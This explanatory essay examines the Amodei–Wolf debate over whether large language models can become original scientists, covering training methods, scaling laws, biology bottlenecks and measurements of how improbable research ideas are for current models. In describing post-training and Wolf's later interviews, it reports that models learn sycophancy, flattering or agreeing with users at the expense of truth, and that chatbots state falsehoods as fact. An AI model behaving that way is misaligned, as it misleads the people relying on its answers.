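# Geniuses or compliant answerers? The dispute between Dario Amodei and Thomas Wolf over AI scientists

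## The exchange and the terms it uses

Dario Amodei and Thomas Wolf disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI), built roughly as companies build it today, will make great scientific discoveries. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI could soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and make a century's progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Wolf, the chief science officer of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, answered in March 2025 that current trends would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Both had in mind large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to make it useful. Both men wrote essays that argued mostly from examples and reported no experiments,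 and Amodei said that his predictions were guesses.

### The two men

Amodei came to AI from biology. According to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, he earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, headed research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic develops the Claude models and studies how to reduce the risks of advanced AI. In his biology research, he collected data on the proteins in cells while working on mass spectrometry, and he built probes for studying small groups of neurons. His essay draws on that experience, and its boldest claims concern those fields.

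Wolf is one of the three founders of Hugging Face. Much of the AI world uses its website to share open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says more than 18 million people use the site and have shared more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. He was announcing Nvidia's agreement to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the sale should close in the first half of 2027. Wolf's job is to back long-range projects a year or two ahead of the field, as he and his interviewer discussed in Sequoia Capital's *Building the "App Store" for Robots*.

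Both men have a commercial stake in the matter. Anthropic sells the technology whose future Amodei describes, and he conceded in the essay that AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists". Hugging Face also depends on enthusiasm for AI, but mainly for open models, so doubts about the promises of a closed laboratory like Anthropic do Wolf's company little harm. Amodei spends much of his public life warning about AI and Wolf builds it for a living, so the dispute is not between a booster and a doomster.

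### The two essays

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* on his own website in October 2024. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted part of it that month, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Amodei sketches what the world might look like "if everything goes right" with powerful AI. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of fast copies. He argues that once such AI exists, biology and medicine will make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

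Wolf answered on 6 March 2025 in a post on X and a longer essay on his blog. He had aired the view at an event a few days before. He says Amodei's essay amazed him when he first read it, but much of it looked like wishful thinking when he reread it a few days later. In *The Einstein AI model*, he argues that developers are training excellent students, who answer other people's questions and do not doubt what they have learned. He believes the most important advances come from people who do doubt it, so more of the same training will not bring about the compressed century.

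Wolf's claim is about the current way of training AI, and he leaves room for a different way to succeed. He expects yes-men "if we just continue on current trends", and he says the models will not deliver scientific revolutions until someone finds a way to make them question their own knowledge.

### What Amodei wrote and what Wolf reported

Wolf misquotes Amodei as promising a "country of Einsteins sitting in a data center". Amodei's words were "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The change helps Wolf's argument, because his essay uses Einstein as the model of a scientist who defies what everyone believes. Amodei defined his geniuses by ability. They prove theorems, write good novels and produce difficult software, and most of that doesn't require defying accepted opinion.

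Wolf's second change widens the scope of the claim. In his version, "all the scientific discoveries of the 21st century" will arrive within 5 to 10 years. Amodei wrote of "all the progress in biology and medicine", and extended the same estimate to neuroscience. He was cautious about physics, where he thought a shortage of data from particle accelerators might hold back even a superintelligent theorist. Wolf's main example of a breakthrough, special relativity, comes from physics, for which Amodei had made no such forecast.

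Wolf also describes the geniuses as arriving "over a year or two". Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, then set the question aside and counted his 5 to 10 years from whenever it arrives. This distortion is milder, since 2026 was a year or two away, but Wolf treats Amodei's possible date as a prediction.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler repeated the misquotation when he discussed Wolf's essay in *Artificial Iconoclasts*, attributing the "country of Einsteins" to Amodei. Anyone who knows the argument only through Wolf or his readers will think Amodei forecast a new Einstein in every science.

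Most of Wolf's objection probably still holds after the correction. One of his examples is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique that came out of a bacterial immune system, and CRISPR is also the first item on Amodei's list of the discoveries he expects AI to multiply. If LLMs cannot make the kind of mental leap that Wolf sees in CRISPR, then Amodei's forecast is in doubt even in biology, the field he made it about. The correction does remove the suggestion that Amodei must show AI overturning physics.

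### How developers make a language model

Wolf's later statements depend on how LLMs work. An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

The first stage of training is pre-training. Developers run the function over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each position a program looks up which token really came next and nudges the weights so that this token would have received a higher probability. In symbols, pre-training lowers the sum

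$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it, having seen everything before it. With natural logarithms, a true next token that the model rated at one in two adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one that it rated at one in a thousand adds about 6.9. Nobody programs in grammar, chemistry or arithmetic. The model picks them up to the extent that they help it guess.

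After pre-training, a model can reliably do little except continue text. Given an exam question, it may write four more, because exam papers usually contain many questions in a row. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Much of this stage uses human ratings. People compare answers and pick the better one, developers train a scoring program on those choices, and they then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. Developers also give the model tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests to pass, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct results. Post-training therefore affects how a model reasons as well as how it responds to users.

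People tend to like answers that match their views, so a model that developers tune to please raters can learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that models inherit a vast range of humanlike "personas" in pre-training from the human work they learn from. He adds that researchers believe post-training mostly selects among these personas, more than it instils a new goal. If that is right, the personas should include a stubborn, sceptical scientist, and whether post-training brings out or suppresses that character is a practical question. Amodei was discussing safety and does not draw this conclusion, but it bears on Wolf's complaint about obedient students.

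An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In practice, it is an LLM that software runs in a loop. The software gives the LLM a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a way to run code or the controls of a laboratory robot. The LLM writes an action, and the software performs it and adds the result to the text the LLM reads next. This repeats until the task is finished or it reaches a limit.

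Amodei's geniuses are agents that take on jobs lasting hours, days or weeks, order materials, direct experiments, and ask for clarification when they need it, as a good employee would. The model in Wolf's essay mostly answers exam questions. This difference affects how to read the evidence, because a chatbot that fails to question a textbook in a single reply may behave differently when it has a week, a laboratory and results that contradict the textbook.

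### What each man said afterwards

Wolf repeated and sharpened his case through 2025. In June he told Fortune at the VivaTech conference in Paris that "in science, asking the question is the hard part," and that once someone has asked it, the answer is often quite obvious (Beatrice Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*). This distinction between problem finding and posed problems recurs throughout the dispute. Problem finding is choosing or inventing the question. A posed problem is a question that somebody else has stated, with a recognisable standard for a correct answer. Wolf thinks models are getting very good at posed problems but are very bad at problem finding.

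He also told Nolan that models "are just trying to predict the most likely thing", while great discoveries and great art are seldom likely. This argument is much less prominent in the March essay. His description is fair for pre-training but fits post-training less well, because developers then reward answers that raters prefer or that pass a check, whether or not those answers were likely to begin with. "Likely" also means likely given the preceding text, so after a page of measurements that refute a theory, the most likely next sentence may be that the theory is wrong. The prediction objective therefore does not by itself rule out unorthodox conclusions, though it may well make them rarer.

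The same month, at a conference in London, Wolf applied his view to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Newcomer's *Novelty and Discovery* (2025), he said such models "explore the field of possibilities" without inventing a new way to play. This is a severe judgment of a system that had won its creators a Nobel Prize the year before and that Amodei treats as a proof of principle.

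CNBC interviewed Wolf in October 2025, and Newsio's *Why current AI models won't make scientific breakthroughs* reproduces the text. Wolf faulted chatbots for tending to side with the person using them and for predicting the most likely next token, whereas a scientist looks for something "surprisingly unlikely, but actually is true". CNBC's reporter, unlike Wolf in March, quoted Amodei's claim accurately, with its restriction to biology and medicine. Wolf still rejected the claim for current models, but he expected them to serve as a "co-pilot for a scientist", helping a person to generate ideas.

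Over those months the meaning of "yes-men" broadened. In the March essay it described a model that defers chiefly to its training data, meaning what textbooks and experts hold. By October it also described a model that defers to the user. These are separate failings, since a model whose user disputes the textbook can defer to only one of them. An experiment on sycophancy therefore provides some evidence about Wolf's October complaint but rather little about his March one.

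Amodei went on using his phrase for new purposes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel to his 2024 essay. He repeats his definition of powerful AI in full, then asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a literal country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared around 2027. He allows that these geniuses might be anything from "completely pliant and obedient" to alien in their motives. This is the closest he comes to Wolf's subject, but he is concerned with who would control an obedient country and does not discuss whether it could discover anything.

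In June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on what governments should do. By then he thought the country of geniuses was likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI as developers add computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". He kept his biology forecast, but his concern had shifted to drug approval. He expected AI to produce many more drug candidates, including entirely new forms of therapy, and warned that they would overwhelm an approval process that typically takes 7 to 8 years.

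Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have answered Wolf directly, and Wolf does not seem to have returned to the subject in 2026. His interest has moved to robots. According to a speaker's profile published with Wolf and Rombach's recorded conference conversation, *AI of the Hurricane* (2025), he discussed robotics at a 2026 event and called humanoid machines "slightly scary".

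## Amodei's argument that many expert AIs would speed up discovery

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei supposes that AI of a certain power exists, then asks what would still slow science down, and by how much. His answer depends mostly on how biologists work and hardly at all on how companies train language models, which is one reason he and Wolf can seem to be answering different questions.

### What powerful AI means

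Amodei's full definition of powerful AI has six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
2. It can use whatever a person working at a computer can use (text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), and more skilfully than the most capable people.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where necessary.
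4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design its own.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do, and developers might train some groups of them for particular jobs.

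Amodei based the speed in the fifth property on models that already existed in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He based the number of copies on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027.

The first property, intelligence, matters far more to the argument. Amodei defines it in a footnote as a general ability to solve problems, which includes creativity as well as reasoning, learning and planning. A model that answered every question superbly but never had an idea of its own would not qualify as powerful AI, however many copies ran. Amodei expects powerful AI to be similar in form to the LLMs of 2024, though he allows that it might need different training. Wolf could therefore accept everything Amodei writes about powerful AI and still deny that anybody is building it.

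### Returns to intelligence and what limits them

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such AI would do. In one, AI builds better AI and solves every scientific problem within days. In the other, extra intelligence adds very little because data is scarce and society moves slowly. To find a middle position, he borrows the economic idea of the marginal return to labour, which is the extra output a business gets from one more worker when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes to ask, in the same way, how much faster a task would go with more or better intelligence, and what would run short next.

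Amodei lists five things that could limit discovery. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists must often run experiments one after another because each depends on the results of the last. The second is a lack of data, which made him cautious about physics.

The third is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, which means that tiny errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the error starts at size $\varepsilon$ and grows as $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the system, then a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size $\Delta$. That happens after a time

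$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Because of the logarithm, a measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast by only about $14/\lambda$. Amodei thinks greater intelligence would also extend forecasts only a little. In a late 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he guessed that an AI "a zillion times smarter" than people might predict the economy only about a year ahead.

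The fourth limit is human laws, habits and governments. Amodei names nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that worked well but achieved less than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear. The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase each bit.

Amodei expects many of these limits to hold AI back at first, but thinks it will increasingly find ways around them. For example, AI might make it possible to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator to supply data that physicists lack. This view is reasonable but hard to refute, because he could describe almost any obstacle as one that AI has not overcome yet.

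### From one major discovery a year to ten

Amodei thinks the main limits in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, with human constraints coming later, in clinical trials. Many biologists conclude that AI can analyse their data but cannot give them more or better data. Amodei answers that they are picturing a tool, whereas he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a professor who once had 50 graduate students would have 1,000 AI ones, which would read the literature, order equipment, inspect images for contamination and decide what to try next. He also said that the AI systems would later run the laboratory.

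Amodei's central inference starts from his estimate that biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year, and that these few discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for observing living things or changing them precisely. He lists CRISPR, advanced microscopes, the reading and writing of genomes, and optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. He also includes mRNA vaccines, CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, and a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that tools matter so much because biologists mostly cannot see what is going on inside a body and can do even less to change it.

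Amodei then claims that biologists would make such discoveries at least ten times as often "if there were a lot more talented, creative researchers". He thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries, so the whole field would speed up about tenfold.

The word "mostly" matters here. Suppose major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and the other half carries on at its old pace. Then a tenfold rise in discoveries speeds up the whole by

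$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5,$$

which is impressive but only about half of what he forecasts. To get the full tenfold, AI must also speed up the ordinary work that turns a discovery into something useful. Amodei's virtual biologists would do that work too, so he has an answer. But he also points out that CRISPR has needed constant improvement since its invention, to reach the right cells and avoid editing the wrong genes, before doctors could use it safely in people. Work of that kind involves a great many slow experiments. His starting figures are also rough. He offers one discovery a year and half of progress as a biologist's impressions, and does not count anything.

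He gives four reasons for thinking that intelligence is what is scarce.

Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. Amodei takes this as a sign of skill. If discoveries came from long random searches, the time experiments take would more likely limit the pace of discovery. Repeated success suggests skill, but it would also occur if a first success brought a scientist money, equipment and the best students, making a second easier.

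Amodei's next reason is that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. He writes that biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If his history is right, this is the best of his four reasons, because a system that has read everything is well placed to connect published facts that nobody has put together. But he also counts delays that arose because other scientists would not support a promising idea, citing the inventor of mRNA vaccines. In such cases somebody already had the idea, so more intelligence would help only if the new geniuses were better than human reviewers at judging unfashionable work. If they had absorbed the field's opinions along with its facts, all million copies might reject the same proposal.

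He also observes that successful projects were often scrappy or began as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. But he looks only at projects that succeeded. Scrappy projects that failed leave little record, so his examples cannot show how often a clever person with a small budget succeeds.

His last reason is that many major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time. His argument depends on this point, because a million scientists would be of little use if each had to wait for another to finish. He believes that scientists who were smarter and better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds of discoveries. He cites AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, Google DeepMind's system for designing proteins, as a proof of principle, though he admits that each is a narrow tool in a narrow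 domain.

All four reasons concern human scientists, who differ in training, temperament and luck. A million copies of one model would differ much less. Giving groups of copies extra training, as Amodei suggests, would vary their skills but might not vary their hunches, and a field gains little when many researchers have the same hunch.

### Why ten times and not a hundred

Fast thinking alone would not produce a tenfold gain. If scientists spend half of a project thinking and half waiting for cells to grow, instant thought would only halve the time. The rest of the gain must come from running more projects at once and needing fewer experiments in each. Amodei expects AI to also reduce the number of experiments, by learning more from the first round and focusing the next on the important questions.

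Amodei thinks this speedup has a limit, however, because scientists must repeat experiments and redesign hardware some minimum number of times to learn things that nobody could work out by logic. If a project needs $n$ rounds in sequence and each takes a time $\ell$, it cannot finish sooner than $n\ell$. Five successive rounds of mouse experiments at six months each take two and a half years, however many laboratories work on the problem.

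Amodei is open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he very much doubts that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one, because most of the important chains of experiments take longer than a year. Running more projects in parallel could increase total progress almost without limit, but it would not shorten any single chain. The potential for parallel work is also why he considers tenfold a cautious figure. Whether it is cautious depends on how many discoveries are independent, which he can judge only from his experience as a biologist.

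### Clinical trials

Drug trials look like an obvious objection, since a new medicine normally spends years in them. Amodei replies that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. The statistics support him. In a standard trial that compares two groups, each group needs roughly

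$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

patients, where $\delta$ is the difference the drug makes and $\sigma$ measures how much patients vary anyway. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he hoped trials that take a year to enrol 5,000 people could become trials that enrol 500 in two months. By this formula, a tenfold cut in numbers calls for a drug about 3.2 times as effective, or for a more precise way to measure its effect.

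Amodei's precedent for fast trials is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months and, he thinks, could have approved in about two. If a good drug took about a year from start to finish and researchers needed only a few attempts at each disease, trials would fit within his 5 to 10 years. But the vaccines are a favourable example, because they were developed in an emergency and researchers could quickly tell from infections whether they worked. To test a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait for people to grow old. Amodei accepts that research on ageing faces this delay, and adds in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without anybody yet being able to tell.

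The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that most trials fail because the drug does not work. This somewhat supports Amodei's argument, since a better understanding of biology should produce fewer ineffective drugs. But Amodei conceded in the same interview that somebody must also manufacture each cure, get it approved and deliver it, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio after 50 years of having a vaccine.

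In June 2026, Amodei warned that AI would overwhelm drug regulators. He wanted agencies to prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and statistical comparison groups in place of some human volunteers. The warning is consistent with the 2024 essay, which already called trials too slow, but it makes the medical part of his forecast depend much more on regulators' choices than his claim about discoveries does.

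Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the economist Tyler Cowen expects radical change to take 50 or 100 years. Amodei had some sympathy for this view. He has found that large organisations resist new technology until a few insiders who understand it can point to a competitor already using it, and that the organisations then move fairly quickly. He called his own estimate of 5 to 10 years "just an instinct".

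### Slow experiments and complex cells

Within weeks of Amodei's essay, Niko McCarty objected in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) that many obstacles in biology are physical and that better computation will not remove them. McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes for biology but thinks Amodei passes over laboratory work too quickly.

Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in nearly every experiment in molecular biology, can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it stopped falling around 2020. Biologists are also still bad at predicting what cells will do. If they move a plant gene into *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, they can't know whether it will work until they try. When scientists deleted an important gene called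 Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the others seemed entirely normal.

McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse. His laboratory spent six months on a failing project before finding that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling the reaction. A genius in a datacenter might suspect the gasket sooner than a tired student would, but it would need a camera or an assistant to notice the oily film in the dish.

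Amodei and McCarty also disagree about whether tools or understanding come first. Amodei thinks that new tools let biologists understand cells despite their complexity. McCarty thinks that tools such as CRISPR come from a deeper understanding of cells, which requires better data and therefore many slow experiments. If McCarty is right, AI will be fully useful in biology only after much of that slow work is done.

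Amodei gave his fullest response to this kind of objection on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he conceded that some biological systems are so complex that "just running the experiment is going to beat any modeling", however smart the modeller. His forecast therefore relies on AI to choose experiments well, run many at once and invent better instruments, not on a simulated cell. McCarty's own remedies resemble the inventions on Amodei's list. He suggests cheaper DNA and faster-growing microbes, such as one that doubles every 9.4 minutes where *E. coli* takes 20, and he praises methods that swell a specimen so that microscopes can show finer detail. McCarty agrees that AI would probably bring such advances sooner, so he and Amodei disagree largely about pace.

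Amodei says less about cost. His five limiting factors do not include money or laboratory space, and he mentions expensive facilities only as a source of delay. But a thousand AI graduate students need far more benches, chemicals and mice than 50 human ones. Past discoveries may well have come from scrappy projects, but a country that runs hundreds of such projects at once needs a very large budget and laboratories that have yet to be built.

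### Why Amodei expects such AI at all

The 2024 essay leaves aside whether and when powerful AI will arrive. Amodei gave his reasons for expecting it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. The main one is the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. As developers add computing power and training tasks, he writes, models get predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure".

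The early laws described pre-training. A model's prediction error $L$ falls as developers use more computing power $C$, roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same proportion, so steady progress requires developers to keep multiplying their spending. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for reaching a goal. Scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of the training time, and so do scores on a wide range of other tasks.

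On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei offered a guess about why this happens, which he called "pure speculation". Language contains some very common patterns, such as grammar, and many rarer ones, such as the structure of an argument or a novel idea. Small networks learn only the common patterns, and bigger ones learn more of the rare ones. If he is right, developers will reach originality with their current approach, whereas Wolf believes they need a different one.

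Amodei's best evidence for now is that larger models have overcome the limits critics described. Critics said first that models could handle grammar but not meaning, and then that they could not reason. Amodei does not treat this history as proof. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that scaling laws are "empirical regularities", and he is betting that they will continue.

His other reason is that AI speeds up its own development. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code, and that one generation of models might be building the next by itself within a year or two. Soon afterwards he told Patel that coding models made the overall work perhaps 15 to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but were 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous.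 This feedback mainly affects how soon powerful AI arrives. Faster work on the same kind of model would produce Wolf's excellent students sooner, unless AI researchers also discovered a new way to train models, which Wolf does not rule out.

The weakest part of the scaling argument is the phrase "able to measure". A developer can check a proof or a program within minutes, but may need years to learn whether a strange idea in biology was a good one, so originality is hard to measure and reward. Amodei acknowledged this problem to Patel, saying that his one "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR".

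Amodei was still almost certain that models would learn to do tasks that people cannot check, because he already saw skills carry over to them from tasks that people can check. He compared this with OpenAI's early models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out the relation between them, which nobody had taught it. Patel asked why Amodei needed to separate the two kinds of task if models generalise so well. Amodei replied that if he was wrong, models would master everything checkable and carry over much, but not all, of that skill to the rest. Such models would be very capable versions of the student Wolf describes. Since CRISPR is the first discovery on Amodei's 2024 list, his small doubt concerns the kind of discovery that his whole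 forecast for biology depends on.

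## Wolf's argument that good answerers do not make revolutions

Wolf's essay and interviews support his forecast of yes-men with four claims that he does not keep apart:

- Genius differs in kind from success at school.
- A model that learns by predicting text favours the expected answer, and a breakthrough is an unexpected one.
- Companies train assistants to please, so the assistants praise ideas that they should attack.
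- Developers measure progress with exams that have known answers, so they build models that pass exams.

Any of these could be true without the others, and each would call for a different remedy.

### The straight-A student

Wolf starts with his own life. He came from a small village, got top marks all through school, entered a leading French engineering school and was then accepted for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He could see where a professor was heading and predict the exam questions. When he began research, he was shocked to find himself "pretty average, underwhelming, mediocre". His colleagues had interesting ideas, while he came up with minor variations on known theories. He also found it hard to doubt what he had learned, and suspects he was no Einstein partly because he was so good at school.

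VentureBeat reported that Wolf attended MIT. According to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Thom Wolf*, he earned a doctorate in statistical and quantum physics at Sorbonne University and ESPCI, then worked in patent law.

One man's career is weak evidence, and this one has a dull statistical explanation. Universities choose doctoral students largely by their marks, so nearly everyone around Wolf had probably been a top student too. Marks can't explain much of the difference between such people, even if they predict research ability fairly well in general. Suppose the correlation between the two is $r$ in the whole population, and selection shrinks the spread of marks to a fraction $u$ of what it was. Among the people selected, the correlation falls to

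$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 0.25, $r'$ is only about 0.14. Many brilliant students will therefore become average researchers, whether or not school makes people less original.

The story is more useful as an account of how someone might be good at answering but not at questioning. Wolf did well at school by predicting what his examiners wanted. Somebody who does that for 20 years gets little practice at deciding that the examiner is wrong, and an LLM only predicts during pre-training.

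A guest author on Anthropic's website takes a milder view, suggesting that LLMs may "need to go to graduate school" before they can do science from start to finish. This author treats being a student as a stage, whereas Wolf treats it as a type of mind. People get through that stage by attempting research, failing, and hearing from a supervisor what went wrong. To train an LLM like this, a developer would need a reliable way to tell good research from bad, which is much harder than marking an exam.

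Models also have fewer chances than students to practise originality. *Creative Priming* (2026) borrows the scholar Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in human history. A student can practise by rediscovering things that others already know, but a model trained on nearly everything written has little left to rediscover, so an idea that is new to it is more likely to be new to everyone.

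### Likely text and unlikely truths

Wolf's technical argument, which he made to Fortune and CNBC, is that models predict what is likely, while scientists look for what is unlikely but true. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people usually write, so common phrases and opinions become its defaults. According to *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), this affects content as well as style, because topics frequent in the training text tend to be frequent in the output. A 2025 survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, says that in science, next-token prediction favours small extensions of existing work and discourages "bold conceptual leaps".

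However, an unlikely idea does not need unlikely words. A paragraph that proposes a heresy may consist of perfectly ordinary sentences once it has taken one unusual turn near the start. The software that runs a model can also make such turns more common. It usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature, $T$, adjusts them:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

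If three continuations have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the rarest is chosen about seven times as often.

A higher temperature makes every rare continuation more likely, and most of them are rare because they are wrong. It therefore helps a model produce new ideas but not good ones, and a creative idea has to be both. Siegler wondered whether hallucinations, the falsehoods that chatbots state as fact, might be necessary for AI to think. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that the mechanisms that let a model write imaginatively also lead it to fabricate.

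Prompting has the same weakness. Wolf wants a system that writes "What if everyone is wrong about this?" when every textbook disagrees. Any chatbot will write that on request, and will also list reasons why germs do not cause disease. Sampling or prompting for unusual ideas therefore rebuts the claim that models cannot produce them, but the scarce skill is telling which idea deserves a year of laboratory work. The guest author on Anthropic's website has a similar complaint about automated research systems, which run hundreds or thousands of trials and "define the best one as interesting".

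*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how improbable real research ideas are for current models. In its test, a model must arrive at the central idea of a paper it has never seen. The model generates multiple-choice questions, such as which field the paper belongs to, and assigns each possible answer a probability in advance. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the right answers but can pass on nothing else. A right answer to which the first model assigned probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits to a running total, so an answer given 30% adds about 1.7 bits. If the total for the whole search is $K$ bits, the first model would have reached the idea without help with probability at least $2^{-K}$.

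The test used 87 deep learning papers that topped Hugging Face's daily list between May and September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, the best single model at recovering a paper's central idea and how it works, needed a median of 69.9 bits. This means only that its chance of reaching a typical idea unaided is at least about one in a billion trillion.

The figure supports Wolf less than it seems to, because it is a minimum and concerns one particular paper. Any given scientist was also very unlikely to write any given paper. Wen and colleagues warn that a model may generate good ideas even when it finds other people's improbable. Their comparisons between models are more informative. GLM 5.3, an open model, has the same pre-training as GLM 5.2 but different post-training. On a separate set of 40 papers, with an easier standard that asked only for the right research direction, it needed a median of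 53.4 bits, against 100.6 for the older model. That raises the minimum probability more than 100 trillion times, so pre-training alone does not determine how likely a model is to reach a new idea.

More thinking by a single model helped less reliably. When Wen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 its maximum reasoning effort, its median score rose from 45.0 to 54.6 bits (lower is better), while combining two separate runs at the lower setting cut it to 41.6. On the main test, a mixture of three models from Anthropic and OpenAI lowered the score for the full idea from 69.9 to 55.8 bits. Amodei's "country of geniuses" may therefore need several different models as well as many copies of one.

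One detail favours Wolf. Much of the help Opus 5 needed was with missing concepts, and in nearly a quarter of those cases it needed the first letters of a term because none of its own suggestions was right.

### Filling the gaps between known facts

Wolf calls what LLMs do with knowledge "manifold filling". A manifold is a curve or surface, or the equivalent in more dimensions, and filling it means working out points between those that people already know. Suppose a child was 102 cm tall at age 4 and 115 cm at age 6. Interpolating along a straight line between the two measurements gives 108.5 cm at age 5, which is probably close. Extending the same line to age 40 predicts a height of 3.36 metres, because the two measurements don't show that people stop growing.

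An LLM has billions of facts, compared with two in this example, and the surface through them is far more complicated. In Wolf's picture, the LLM's answers are reliable between the facts, but a paradigm shift lies somewhere off the surface.

The picture is helpful but has two weaknesses. One is that filling gaps can itself be important science. The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the properties of undiscovered elements from those of their neighbours in his periodic table. Wolf could fairly answer that drawing up the table was the revolutionary step.

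The metaphor's other weakness is that "between" depends on how one arranges the facts. Bacterial immunity is far from gene editing if biology is arranged by topic, but close if it is arranged by function, since both involve cutting DNA at a chosen place. CRISPR, one of Wolf's examples of a paradigm shift, was therefore a leap or a short step depending on the arrangement, so nobody can use the metaphor to predict which discoveries an LLM will fail to make.

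Wolf's essay also makes the factual claim that LLMs hold all of humanity's knowledge and yet have not "generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts". Interconnects' *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science* quotes an interviewer who had put much the same objection to Amodei. The challenge was fair in March 2025, but it no longer holds for new knowledge in general. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis that November.

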